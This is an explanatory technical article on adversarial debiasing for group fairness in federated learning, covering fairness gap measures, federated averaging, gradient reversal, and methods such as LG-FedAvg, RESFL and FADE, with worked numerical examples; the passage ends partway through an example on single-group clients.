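# Adversarial training for group fairness in federated learning

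## What do group fairness, federated averaging and adversarial debiasing mean?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations who hold it. Each holder, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own records, and a central server combines the copies into one. Group fairness is a family of statistical conditions requiring a model's decisions or mistakes to occur at similar rates in groups that differ in a sensitive attribute, such as sex or race. Adversarial debiasing is one method of meeting such a condition. A second model, the adversary, learns to predict the sensitive attribute from the first model's internal computations, and the first model learns to make those predictions fail.

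Several regional banks might want a shared model to predict whether loan applicants will repay, since no single bank has many past loans to learn from. *Federated Machine Learning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) lists competition, privacy law and slow administrative procedure as reasons why such organisations seldom merge their records. Hospitals face similar obstacles. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) describes medical records scattered across many health systems, and lists "unexpected imbalances in model accuracy" among the risks of training on them without bringing them together.

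The banks worry that the model will treat women and men differently. Leaving sex off the application form does not prevent this. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that the remaining fields often predict sex, so a model can infer it from, say, occupation and working hours.

Research on group fairness in federated learning is recent. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (Salazar, Araujo and colleagues, 2024, since updated) covers 48 works up to March 2025, the oldest from 2020. It classifies only three of them under adversarial learning.

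### Measuring the gap between groups

Suppose the banks try their model on 1,000 past applicants whose repayment they already know, with these results:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Applicants who repaid | 300 | 200 |
| Repayers the model approves | 270 | 150 |
| Applicants who defaulted | 200 | 300 |
| Defaulters the model approves | 40 | 30 |
| All approvals | 310 | 180 |

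The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions, regardless of each person's true label. If a model approves 310 of 500 men (62%) and 180 of 500 women (36%), the gap is 26 percentage points.

The equalized odds gap compares error rates among people with the same true label. Among applicants who repaid, the model approves 90% of the men and 75% of the women, a difference of 15 points. Among those who defaulted, it approves 20% of the men and 10% of the women, a difference of 10 points. Papers combine these two differences in different ways. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) adds them, which gives 25 points. *FairBalance* (2021) uses the average odds difference, which is the mean of the two, or 12.5 points. Equal opportunity, a laxer condition, compares only people who deserve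 the favourable outcome, so its gap is 15 points. A gap of 12.5 in one paper and 25 in another may therefore describe the same model, so comparing published figures requires checking the formulas first.

Researchers disagree about which gap the banks should care about. A perfect model would approve exactly the 300 men and 200 women who repay, giving an equalized odds gap of zero but a demographic parity gap of 20 points. Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity therefore rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups differ in their true rates. They also object that it allows careless treatment of one group. A bank could satisfy demographic parity by approving 250 men who would all repay and 250 women chosen at random, of whom only about 100 would repay. They add that this can happen unintentionally when there is little training data for one group. Equalized odds, on the other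 hand, treats the recorded outcome as the standard of who deserved what. Salazar and colleagues accept that demographic parity ignores individual merit, but consider it useful when the goal is equal representation or the correction of systemic bias.

The banks cannot in general satisfy both criteria. Suppose the model satisfies equalized odds, approving a share *t* of repayers and a share *f* of defaulters in each group. In the table, 60% of men and 40% of women repay, so the model approves 0.6*t* + 0.4*f* of the men and 0.4*t* + 0.6*f* of the women. These rates differ by 0.2(*t* − *f*), which is zero only if *t* equals *f*. In that case, the model is no better than chance at telling repayers from defaulters.

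### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm for training the banks' model is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, designed at Google with mobile phones in mind. Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of round *t* the server picks some or all of the clients and sends them the current parameters $w_t$. Each client *k* splits its own data into small batches and takes a gradient step on each one, usually going through its data several times, and ends with its own parameters $w_{t+1}^k$. It sends these back, and the server averages them, weighting each client by its number of records $n_k$ out of the total *n* held by the clients taking part:

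$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Suppose one bank has 8,000 loans and another has 2,000, and both make five passes over their data in batches of 50. The larger bank takes 800 steps and the smaller one takes 200. If the larger bank returns a value of 1.0 for some parameter and the smaller returns 0.5, the server sets the parameter to 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

If every client took just one step, using all its data at once, this average would exactly equal the result of one gradient step on the pooled data. McMahan and colleagues let clients take many steps because communication is the bottleneck. This cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100, but the equality no longer holds. It is also not obvious that averaging the parameters of separately trained neural networks should give a useful network, so they tested this with pairs of digit-recognition networks, each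 trained on its own 600 images. The average was bad when the two networks started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same ones, it had a much lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg relies on this by starting every client in a round from the same $w_t$.

Heterogeneous data, also called non-IID data, is data whose distribution differs from client to client. The loss that one client minimises can then be a very poor guide to the loss over all clients. Banks in different regions, for example, will differ in incomes, loan sizes and who applies. Differences in who applies can create an unfair gap that no single bank measures. Suppose the shared model approves 70% of applicants at a northern bank and 30% at a southern one, men and women alike. Both banks measure a demographic parity gap of zero. But if 400 men and 100 women apply in the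 north, and 100 men and 400 women in the south, the model approves 62% of all men and 38% of all women. The weights used in federated averaging can make unfairness worse. Salazar and colleagues note that clients with more data count for more, so a group concentrated in small clients has less influence on the model.

All this assumes that the banks record the same kinds of facts about different people, an arrangement that Yang and colleagues call horizontal federation. Their example is two regional banks with few customers in common. In vertical federation, the clients hold different facts about the same people. The example here is a bank and an online retailer in one city. Most residents are customers of both, but the bank knows their income and credit history, while the retailer knows what they browse and buy. Each holds only the part of the model that uses its own columns, so the two must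 cooperate even to make a prediction. The difference affects fairness training because each bank in a horizontal federation may know the sex of its own customers, while in a vertical one perhaps only the bank does, and the retailer has to train without it. Most of the research so far concerns the horizontal case.

### Training against an adversary on one machine

Adversarial debiasing divides the model into parts. An encoder turns the input, here a loan application, into a vector of numbers, the representation. A predictor reads the representation and estimates whether the applicant will repay. The adversary reads the same representation and estimates the applicant's sex. With $\theta_e$, $\theta_p$ and $\theta_a$ for the parameters of encoder, predictor and adversary, the training problem is

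$$\min_{\theta_e,\,\theta_p}\;\max_{\theta_a}\;\; L_{\text{task}}(\theta_e,\theta_p)\;-\;\lambda\, L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_e,\theta_a)$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the predictor's error and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversary's. Because of the minus sign, the adversary maximises the expression by reducing its own error. The encoder minimises it by keeping the predictor's error low and raising the adversary's. A problem in which one set of parameters minimises an expression that another set maximises is called a minimax problem. The adversarial weight λ controls the encoder's trade-off between performing well on the task and hiding sex from the adversary.

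*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) introduced the gradient reversal layer, which solves this problem with ordinary training software. The layer sits between the encoder and the adversary, and one training step goes as follows.

1. A batch of applications passes through the encoder, which produces a representation of each.
2. The predictor reads the representations and outputs its estimates of repayment. The adversary reads them through the reversal layer, which changes nothing in this direction, and outputs its estimates of sex.
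3. The software computes both errors and works backwards to find how each parameter affected them. The predictor and the adversary each take a normal step that lowers their own error.
4. On its way back from the adversary to the encoder, the gradient passes through the reversal layer, which multiplies it by −λ.
5. The encoder adds this reversed gradient to the one from the predictor and takes a step on the sum, so it moves towards better predictions of repayment and worse guesses of sex.

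Suppose that for one parameter of the encoder the task gradient is 0.5 and the adversary's gradient is 0.2. With λ = 1 the encoder uses 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.3, which is a smaller step in the same direction as the task gradient alone would give. With λ = 5 it uses 0.5 − 5 × 0.2 = −0.5 and moves the opposite way, which helps hide sex but makes the predictions of repayment worse.

Implementations differ in where they apply λ, which matters for reproducing results. The later paper *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) has the layer multiply the gradient by −1 and puts λ on the adversary's loss instead. The encoder's step is the same, but λ now scales the adversary's steps too, so a small λ also slows the adversary's training.

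The other common procedure alternates between updating the encoder and predictor while the adversary is held fixed and updating the adversary. Either way, the two sides have to stay roughly in balance. In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2015) explain that the encoder gets weak gradients if the adversary is too strong and uninformative ones if it is too weak. They tried freezing the adversary when its accuracy rose above a threshold such as 90%, and freezing the encoder's side when the adversary's accuracy fell below a threshold such as 60%, which sometimes helped. They also note that an encoder could beat any adversary by giving every applicant the same representation, which would be useless to the predictor. The task loss is meant to prevent this.

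### What a beaten adversary guarantees

If the encoder succeeds completely, the representation is invariant: it has the same distribution for women as for men. Every predictor built on it then satisfies demographic parity, including predictors that nobody had in mind during training. The reason is short. A predictor *g* sees only the representation *Z*, so its approval rate in group *s* is

$$P(g(Z)=1 \mid S=s)=\sum_z P(g(z)=1)\,P(Z=z\mid S=s)$$

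The first factor does not depend on the group, and invariance makes the second factor the same for both groups, so the approval rates are equal. *Generating Fair Universal Representations Using Adversarial Models* (Kairouz, Liao and colleagues, 2022) derives the same result from the data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing a signal cannot add information to it.

Real representations are only roughly invariant, but Madras and colleagues prove that no predictor using a representation can have a demographic parity gap larger than the best possible adversary's score on it. They score an adversary by adding its accuracy on each group and subtracting one. In the banks' table, an adversary that guesses "man" for everyone the loan model approves and "woman" for everyone it refuses correctly identifies 62% of the men and 64% of the women. Its score is 0.26, which is exactly the loan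 model's demographic parity gap. The best possible adversary must score at least as high. So if the best adversary scores only 0.05, no predictor on that representation can have a gap above 5 points. Training may produce an adversary much weaker than the best one, and a low score from a weak adversary doesn't limit the gap.

For equalized odds, the adversary must also receive the true label, in this case whether the person repaid. The encoder then has to remove only the information about sex that repayment doesn't already provide. Madras and colleagues extend their bound to equalized odds. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) attaches the adversary to the predictor's output rather than to the representation, and the same logic applies.

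| The adversary reads | If even the best adversary fails, the result is |
|---|---|
| The representation | Demographic parity for every predictor built on it |
| The representation and the true label | Equalized odds, for that label, for every predictor built on it |
| The prediction | Demographic parity for that predictor |
| The prediction and the true label | Equalized odds for that predictor |
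| The prediction, for repayers only | Equal opportunity for that predictor |

Equalized odds depends on the label, so it applies to only one task. For example, a representation that equalises errors in predicting repayment may not equalise errors in predicting fraud. Kairouz and colleagues make this point when they restrict their universal guarantee to demographic parity.

### Where the idea came from

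Edwards and Storkey trace adversarial training back to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who used it in 1991 to learn representations with independent components. It became popular after 2014, when Ian Goodfellow and colleagues trained an image generator against a second network, which was trained to distinguish the generator's output from real pictures. Ganin and Lempitsky used adversarial training for domain adaptation, in which a model trained on one kind of data, such as film reviews, has to work on another, such as book reviews. Their adversary predicted which domain an example came from.

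Edwards and Storkey produced the first fair representations learned with an adversary by using groups of people in place of domains. They tested the method on census records, predicting whether a person earns over $50,000 with sex as the sensitive attribute, and on hospital records, predicting readmission with race as the sensitive attribute. In most comparisons it did significantly better than an earlier method by Richard Zemel and colleagues, which sorted people into clusters that reveal nothing about their group.

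Two papers in 2018 took the idea in different directions. Zhang and colleagues moved the adversary to the predictor's output and changed the gradient step. They removed the part of the predictor's update that would help the adversary, then subtracted the adversary's gradient. On the census data, their model came within 1% of equalized odds. They also tested a toy problem whose inputs were the sensitive attribute *r* and a measurement *u* that correlates with it. An ordinary model gave both a weight of 0.7. Deleting *r* would still have left its trace in *u*. The debiased model, roughly 0.6*u* − 0.6*r*, kept *r* with a negative weight, which cancels that trace.

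Madras and colleagues kept the adversary on the representation because it is stronger there, and studied what happens when a data owner passes representations to a buyer whose aims are unknown. In their experiments, the representations also led to fair predictions on new tasks, even when the new predictor was not trained to be fair. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) is a recent example of this line of work.

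### Three obstacles to moving it into a federation

All of these methods assume that one machine sees every record along with its sensitive attribute. *Federated Adversarial Debiasing for Fair and Transferable Representations* (Hong, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the FADE method and identified three barriers to dropping that assumption.

One difficulty with using adversarial debiasing in federated learning is keeping the sensitive attribute private. Existing methods need the adversary's loss to cover all groups at once, so the server would have to learn each client's group, which is the kind of disclosure federated learning is meant to avoid. This is less serious for a bank with customers of both sexes, which can train an adversary in-house. A phone belongs to one person, so all its data comes from a single group, and FADE is designed for clients of this kind.

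Another difficulty is that clients must supply extra information for the adversary and do extra computation, which a cheap device may not manage. Hong and colleagues therefore let clients opt out of the adversarial part while still training the main model.

The last is convergence. In 2021 nobody knew how an adversary would affect federated training. Even for training on one machine, Zhang and colleagues could prove that their method reaches a fair model only by assuming that both networks converge and that the adversary's loss is convex in one set of parameters and concave in the other. They acknowledged that neural networks mostly do not satisfy these conditions.

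## How is an adversary for a sensitive attribute combined with federated averaging?

Federated averaging works on any set of parameters, so a developer who adds an adversary to the banks' model has to decide which ones the server should average. The encoder, the predictor and the adversary can each stay on the client or be sent to the server in every round. This choice determines how much each client sends, what it has to know about its own customers, and whether training can remove differences between groups across the whole federation or only within each client.

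LG-FedAvg (local global federated averaging), from *Think Locally, Act Globally* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2020), averages only the predictor, and each client keeps its own encoder and adversary. *RESFL* (Wasif, Moore and Cho, 2025) averages the encoder and the predictor but leaves the adversary on the client. FADE (Hong and colleagues) averages all three.

| Sent to the server and averaged | Kept on the client | What a client must know | What training can equalise | What it cannot equalise |
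|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, predictor, adversary (Hong and colleagues) | Nothing | The sensitive attribute of its records; one group is enough | In principle, groups across the whole federation | No fixed limit, but training may not get there |
| Encoder, predictor (Wasif and colleagues, who also send one fairness score) | Adversary | The sensitive attribute of its records, which must include at least two groups | Groups within each client | Gaps that arise because groups use different clients |
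| Predictor (Liang and colleagues) | Encoder, adversary | The same as in the row above | Groups within each client | The same gaps, and any gap at a client without attribute labels |
| Predictor, adversary | Encoder | The sensitive attribute of its records | In principle, groups across the federation | Unknown, since none of these papers tests it |

In all four rows the adversary reads only the representation, so the target is demographic parity and not equalized odds.

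### What a local adversary misses

Write *K* for the client that holds a person's record. The distribution of the representation *Z* in group *s* is a mixture over clients:

$$P(Z=z\mid S=s)=\sum_k P(K=k\mid S=s)\;P(Z=z\mid K=k,\,S=s)$$

Perfectly defeating the local adversary at each client makes the second factor the same for women and men there, but it does not change the first factor, the share of a group's members who are customers of client *k*. In the earlier example of the northern and southern banks, 80% of the men and 20% of the women were northern customers, which is why the federation had a gap of 24 points although neither bank had one.

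The same thing happens in the representation. Suppose each bank's adversary does no better than chance, but the representation still reveals which bank an applicant came from. An adversary with access to both banks' representations would predict "man" for every northern applicant and "woman" for every southern one. It would correctly classify 80% of the men and 80% of the women, a score of 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, while the two local adversaries each score zero. *AFed* (2025), which trains a generator of artificial examples, starts from the same observation that debiasing on local data alone fails on the global distribution.

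The mixture in the formula would be the same for women and men, whatever the first factor was, if the representation had the same distribution in every group at every client. *Adversarial Versus Federated* (2025) trains an adversary to align representations across clients, though for medical image segmentation, where the clients hold different types of scan and there is no demographic attribute. The adversary improved segmentation for nearly every federated strategy and category of image. For the banks, such an adversary would also erase real regional differences in who repays.

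The adversary could instead run on the server and take as input representations that the clients upload. Hong and colleagues object that uploading representations adds privacy risk and requires more communication. This objection is weaker in vertical federation, where the server may already be combining partial representations from several organisations. *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (2026) uses such an adversary as a baseline.

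### LG-FedAvg: a separate encoder for each client

Liang and colleagues designed LG-FedAvg to improve fairness, send fewer parameters and cope with clients whose data differ. A local encoder compresses each record into a short representation, so the shared predictor that takes it as input can be small. In their experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, clients shared 2,872 of the 64,102 parameters. Total traffic fell by only about a third, because the experiment began with 1,200 rounds of ordinary federated averaging.

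For fairness, client *k* solves the problem from the previous section on its own records:

$$\min_{\theta_e^k,\,\theta_p^k}\;\max_{\theta_a^k}\;\; L_{\text{task}}^k(\theta_e^k,\theta_p^k)\;-\;\lambda\,L_{\text{adv}}^k(\theta_e^k,\theta_a^k)$$

Here $\theta_p^k$ is the client's working copy of the shared predictor. The main statement of the objective leaves out λ, which amounts to setting it to 1, and Liang and colleagues add it for practical use. The client does not update everything at once. It repeats three moves:

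1. The encoder takes a step that lowers the whole expression, with the predictor and the adversary fixed.
2. The predictor takes a step that lowers the task loss on the new representations.
3. The adversary takes a step that lowers its own error on the new representations.

At the end of the round, each client returns only its copy of the predictor, and the server averages the copies, weighted by the number of records. The encoder and the adversary stay on the client, and the adversary is listed as "local" in the experiment settings.

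Separately trained encoders could learn incompatible representations, but Liang and colleagues argue that sharing one predictor keeps them compatible. If a client's encoder drifted towards a representation unlike the others, the predictor would make worse predictions from it, which would raise that client's task loss and push the encoder back.

This design makes it less obvious which model to use for a new person. An existing customer's application goes through the encoder of that customer's bank. For someone whose bank never took part, Liang and colleagues suggest running the application through every client's encoder and averaging the outputs. This requires the server to collect the encoders once, so they do leave the clients. Alternatively, the new bank can train its own encoder. An auditor therefore has to check as many models as there are clients.

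### What the proposition proves

Liang and colleagues support the method with a proposition adapted from work by Gilles Louppe and colleagues. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. *H*(*S*) is the uncertainty about a customer's sex before seeing any data, and *H*(*Y*|*X*) is the uncertainty about repayment that remains after reading the whole application. According to the proposition, if λ = 1 and the minimax problem has a solution at which the objective equals *H*(*Y*|*X*) − *H*(*S*), then the encoder and predictor together predict as well as possible and the representation is independent of sex.

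1. Fix the encoder. The best adversary outputs the true probability of each sex given the representation, so its loss is *H*(*S*|*Z*), the uncertainty about sex that remains after reading *Z*.
2. With that adversary in place, the expression becomes $L_{\text{task}}$ − *H*(*S*|*Z*).
3. The task loss cannot fall below *H*(*Y*|*X*), because the predictor sees nothing that was not in the application. *H*(*S*|*Z*) cannot exceed *H*(*S*), because reading something never adds uncertainty on average. The expression therefore cannot fall below *H*(*Y*|*X*) − *H*(*S*).
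4. It reaches that floor only if both limits hold exactly. The task loss is then as low as it can be, and *Z* reveals nothing about sex.

The proposition's condition is hard to meet. In the first table of the previous section, half of the 1,000 applicants are men, so *H*(*S*) is 1 bit. If the applications predicted repayment perfectly, *H*(*Y*|*X*) would be 0 and the floor would be 0 − 1 = −1. But a representation that supports perfect predictions reveals who repays. Since 60% of repayers and 40% of defaulters are men, knowing whether an applicant repaid leaves 0.971 bits of uncertainty about sex. With perfect predictions, the expression therefore cannot go below −0.971. No solution reaches −1, so the proposition does not apply. The encoder has to give up some accuracy or leave some trace of sex in the representation, and λ sets the balance.

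The proposition also concerns only one client's distribution, since every quantity in the proof belongs to client *k*. Even if all the banks reached the floor, the federation could still have the 24-point gap of the northern and southern banks. This limitation disappears when the clients' data are IID, because each client's distribution then matches the overall one.

### The census experiment

Liang and colleagues tested the fair version on the UCI Adult data, the same census records and income task that Edwards and Storkey used, with race and gender as the sensitive attributes. They measured the adversary by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of another, so 50% is chance. The figures below are percentages averaged over ten runs.

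| | Adversary AUC, IID clients | Accuracy, IID clients | Adversary AUC, non-IID clients | Accuracy, non-IID clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, not trained against an adversary | 65.5 | 83.7 | 64.1 | 83.7 |
| LG-FedAvg, not trained against an adversary | 63.3 | 84.3 | 62.7 | 81.1 |
| LG-FedAvg with adversarial training | 50.1 | 82.1 | 49.8 | 80.1 |

The middle row separates the effect of the adversary from that of local encoders. Keeping the encoders local does little to hide race and gender, lowering the adversary's AUC by about two points. Adversarial training then lowers it to chance. On non-IID clients, accuracy is 3.6 points lower than with FedAvg, with 2.6 points lost from the switch to local encoders and 1.0 from the adversary. On IID clients, the adversary lowers accuracy by 2.2 points. These losses are uncertain because accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation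 of 1.0 to 3.1 points, whereas the fall in the adversary's AUC is far larger than its variation.

An adversary can also score low because it was trained badly. Liang and colleagues checked for this by training a new classifier (a probe) on the finished representations, and it also performed at about chance.

The comparison with FedAvg has two weaknesses. The FedAvg model trained for 50 rounds with 10 passes over the local data in each, while the LG-FedAvg models had 10 passes of local pre-training and 10 of joint training. More importantly, the FedAvg encoder never trained against its adversary. Liang and colleagues considered that impossible, because passing a client's data through a shared model might already violate privacy. Later methods avoid the problem by having the client run the shared encoder on its own machine. The experiment therefore compares adversarial training with no adversarial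 training, and does not show whether local encoders are better for fairness than a shared one.

Liang and colleagues also don't report a demographic parity gap or an equalized odds gap. With IID clients, if no adversary can predict the sensitive attribute from the representation better than chance, the bound of Madras and colleagues implies a small demographic parity gap. With non-IID clients, the gap across the federation is unknown even if every local adversary performs at chance. The equalized odds gap is unknown in both cases because the adversary never saw the true income label. The experiment is also hard to repeat from the instructions published with the code, *Federated Learning with Local and Global Representations*, which list commands for the image experiments but not for this one.

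### A shared encoder with local adversaries

Wasif and colleagues present RESFL as a method for any kind of data, but tested it mainly on object detection for self-driving cars, where the model has to find pedestrians in a picture and the sensitive attribute is skin tone on a ten-level scale. In each round, a client copies the shared model and makes one pass over its pictures, with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and a small adversary. The client then sends back the change in the shared model's parameters but keeps the adversary.

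The published pseudocode resets each client's adversary to the same initial parameters at the start of every round. Taken literally, this gives the adversary one pass over about 7,200 pictures (about 112 steps at a batch size of 64) to learn to recognise skin tone before the next reset. Edwards and Storkey's warning about weak adversaries therefore applies early in every round, when the encoder gets little useful information from the adversary. A client could avoid this by keeping its adversary from one round to the next, which would require no extra communication.

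RESFL also changes how the server averages. The model estimates its own uncertainty, and each client takes the difference between the highest and lowest group uncertainty and divides it by the average over all groups. The client sends this score with its update, and the server weights each client in proportion to exp(−2 × score). If one client reports 0.1 and another 0.5, they get weights of 0.69 and 0.31, regardless of how much data they have. This is meant to favour clients that serve all groups equally well. But Wasif and colleagues' analysis assumes that uncertainty about a group shrinks as the number of examples grows. On that assumption, a client with few images of dark-skinned pedestrians reports a high score and loses influence, even if few other images of them exist in the training data.

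The main test split 32,000 photographs from the FACET dataset evenly and at random among four clients. Compared with FedAvg, the equal opportunity gap fell from 0.236 to 0.196, and mean average precision, the usual measure of detection quality, rose from 0.638 to 0.665. An attack that infers skin tone from the clients' updates succeeded 18% of the time instead of 44%. The disparate impact measure, which compares the groups' rates of favourable outcomes as a ratio, worsened slightly, from 0.216 to 0.229.

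Wasif and colleagues also varied the adversarial weight and the weight on a second loss, which penalises differences in uncertainty between groups.

| Weight on uncertainty loss | Adversarial weight | Mean average precision | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.628 | 0.206 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.586 | 0.285 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.665 | 0.196 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.643 | 0.314 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.584 | 0.415 |

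The gap was wider than FedAvg's 0.236 with the adversary alone and narrower with the uncertainty loss alone. In the last three rows, a stronger adversary made the gap much wider, which Wasif and colleagues attribute to representations so invariant that they lose useful information. The best setting uses an adversarial weight of only 0.01, and there is no run with the same uncertainty weight and no adversary, so the fairness gain may owe little to adversarial training. The description of the set-up gives weights of 0.1 for the adversary and 0.01 for the uncertainty loss, the reverse of the best row, so anyone repeating the work has to choose between them.

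When data is split evenly and at random, each client has a similar mix of groups, so a local adversary misses little by seeing only its own client's data. Wasif and colleagues also tested non-IID data on four and eight clients and found that RESFL still had the best combination of fairness and privacy among the methods compared. They built a variant for clients without attribute labels, which estimates the disparity from the model's uncertainty alone and kept over 90% of the fairness and privacy gains.

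### Averaging all three parts

In FADE, the server sends the encoder, the predictor and the adversary to the clients, and each client trains all three through a gradient reversal layer. The server averages the parameters the clients return and moves its old parameters part of the way towards that average, halfway in the fairness experiments. Hong and colleagues obtained mixed results, which depended on how evenly the groups took part.

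The procedure below describes one round of federated averaging with an adversary. It allows for clients that hold the sensitive attribute for only some of their records, or for none.

```
SERVER, at the start of round t
  if t <= warm-up rounds:  lambda = 0
  else:                    lambda rises gradually to its final value
  send encoder, predictor, adversary and lambda to the chosen clients

CLIENT k, with n_k records, of which m_k include the attribute
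  for each local step:
    draw a batch and compute its representations
    g_task = gradient of the task loss for the encoder
    if the batch has records with the attribute:
      g_adv = gradient of the adversary's loss for the encoder
              (on those records only)
      move the adversary to lower its own loss
    else:
      g_adv = 0
    move the predictor to lower the task loss
    move the encoder along  -(g_task - lambda * g_adv)
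  return encoder, predictor and n_k
  if m_k > 0, also return adversary and m_k

SERVER, at the end of round t
  encoder, predictor = averages weighted by n_k
  adversary          = average weighted by m_k
                       (unchanged if no client returned one)
```

During the warm-up, the encoder learns only the task, so that the predictor becomes useful before the adversary starts to affect the encoder. Hong and colleagues held λ at zero until the task loss had settled, which took 400 of the 700 rounds in their experiment on detecting early cognitive decline. Warm-ups are also common in single-machine training. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) fixes the reversal coefficient at zero for the first five passes over the data. In the procedure above, the adversary keeps learning while λ is zero, because λ scales only the gradient that reaches the encoder.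 If a developer applies λ to the adversary's loss instead, the adversary is still untrained when the warm-up ends.

A client without attribute labels cannot compute the adversary's loss, so it trains on the task alone. It still benefits from a shared encoder, because the averaged encoder includes corrections from clients that have labels. Under LG-FedAvg, such a client's encoder is private, so it receives no corrections from other clients.

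In FADE, a client that opts out of adversarial training returns its copy of the adversary unchanged, and the server averages it with the others. If clients with half the records opt out, the shared adversary moves only half as far as it would if the server averaged only the other clients' copies. Weighting the average by $m_k$ avoids this, but the adversary then trains only on examples from clients that have labels. If women at the other clients have different kinds of applications, the adversary never learns to recognise them.

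If the clients keep their adversaries local, the procedure matches RESFL except for the fairness scores. If they also keep their encoders local, it matches LG-FedAvg.

### One round worked by hand

Suppose the northern bank has 8,000 loans and the southern bank has 2,000. Both record only the length of an applicant's job history, *x*, which is +1 if long and −1 if short. Repayment *y* is +1 or −1, and sex *s* is +1 for men and −1 for women. Each part of the model has a single weight. The encoder computes *z* = *ex*, the predictor estimates *y* as *pz*, and the adversary estimates *s* as *az*. The predictor's and adversary's losses are each half the mean squared error.

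With these choices, the gradients depend on only two facts about a bank: *b*, the average of *xy*, and *c*, the average of *xs*.

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial p}=e(pe-b),\qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial e}=p(pe-b),\qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial a}=e(ae-c),\qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial e}=a(ae-c)$$

At both banks *b* is 0.9, so *x* matches repayment for 95% of applicants. In the north *c* is 0.7, so job history matches sex for 85% of applicants. In the south *c* is 0.1, so they match for 55%. The server sends out *e* = 1, *p* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.5, with λ = 1. Each bank takes one step of size 0.1 on all its data.

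| | North | South | Server's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task gradient for *e* | −0.2 | −0.2 | |
| Adversary's gradient for *e* | −0.1 | 0.2 | |
| Gradient the encoder uses | −0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1 | −0.2 − 0.2 = −0.4 | |
| New *e* | 1.01 | 1.04 | 0.8 × 1.01 + 0.2 × 1.04 = 1.016 |
| New *p* | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| New *a* | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.8 × 0.52 + 0.2 × 0.46 = 0.508 |

During the warm-up, with λ = 0, both banks would have returned 1.02 for *e*. The adversary lowers the northern bank's value to 1.01 and raises the southern bank's to 1.04. In the north, job history reveals more about sex than the adversary has learned so far, so the encoder can hide sex by shrinking *e*. In the south, the adversary relies too much on job history, so the encoder can raise the adversary's error by enlarging *e*. The northern bank has more loans, so its change has more weight in the average.

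One step on the pooled data would give the same result. The pooled *c* is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58, which also gives *e* = 1.016 and *a* = 0.508. After a second local step, the banks' average for *e* is 1.0312, compared with 1.0317 on pooled data. The difference is tiny here, but a real client may take hundreds of steps between averaging rounds.

If the adversaries stayed local, the northern bank would keep *a* = 0.52 and the southern bank *a* = 0.46. As long as *e* stays near 1, *a* would continue to rise towards 0.7 in the north and fall towards 0.1 in the south, whereas a shared adversary would settle near 0.58. The southern adversary would then have almost no effect on its encoder, because job history is only weakly related to sex within the southern bank. Under LG-FedAvg, the banks would also keep their own values of *e*, 1.01 and 1.04, and the server would have only the new value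 of *p*, 0.54.

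## What goes wrong when each client holds data from only one group?

A phone or a smartwatch usually records one person, so all its data has the same value of the sensitive attribute. This is common in human sensing, which uses wearable devices to recognise activities or monitor health. *CurvFed* (2024) says that a fair method for such data must handle clients with a single user and clients with no data on some groups. Organisations can be in a similar position. *Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a hospital that serves mainly one demographic group because of its location.

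### An adversary that always gives the same answer

Suppose a man's phone trains its own adversary. The adversary reads a representation, here a single number *z*, and outputs *D* = σ(*az* + *b*), the probability that the person is a man. Its weights are *a* and *b*, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Its loss is −ln *D*. Raising *b* lowers this loss whatever *z* is, so training can keep raising *b* until the output is "man" for every input. The gradient that reaches the encoder is proportional to 1 − *D*, which fades to zero, and from then on the encoder learns only the task. In the same way, the adversary on a woman's phone ends up always outputting "woman". LG-FedAvg and RESFL keep the adversary on the client, so they cannot make the groups more alike in this setting.

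Other local methods have the same problem. Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *FairFed*, split the Adult census data among five clients, two with only women and three with only men. They tried reweighting, which gives each record a weight so that sex and income become statistically independent in the client's data. If a client has only one sex, the two are already independent, so every weight is 1, and local reweighting did about as well as plain FedAvg. Computing the weights from all clients' data narrowed the equal opportunity gap by 15%. FairFed, which changes how much each client counts in the server's average, narrowed it by 27%.

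An adversary can still learn to tell the groups apart if the server averages the clients' copies of it. Suppose the man's records have an average representation of 0.6 and the woman's 0.2. Both phones start with *a* = *b* = 0, so *D* is 0.5 for everyone, and each takes one step of size 1.

| | New *a* | New *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Man's phone | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Woman's phone | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Server's average | 0.1 | 0 |

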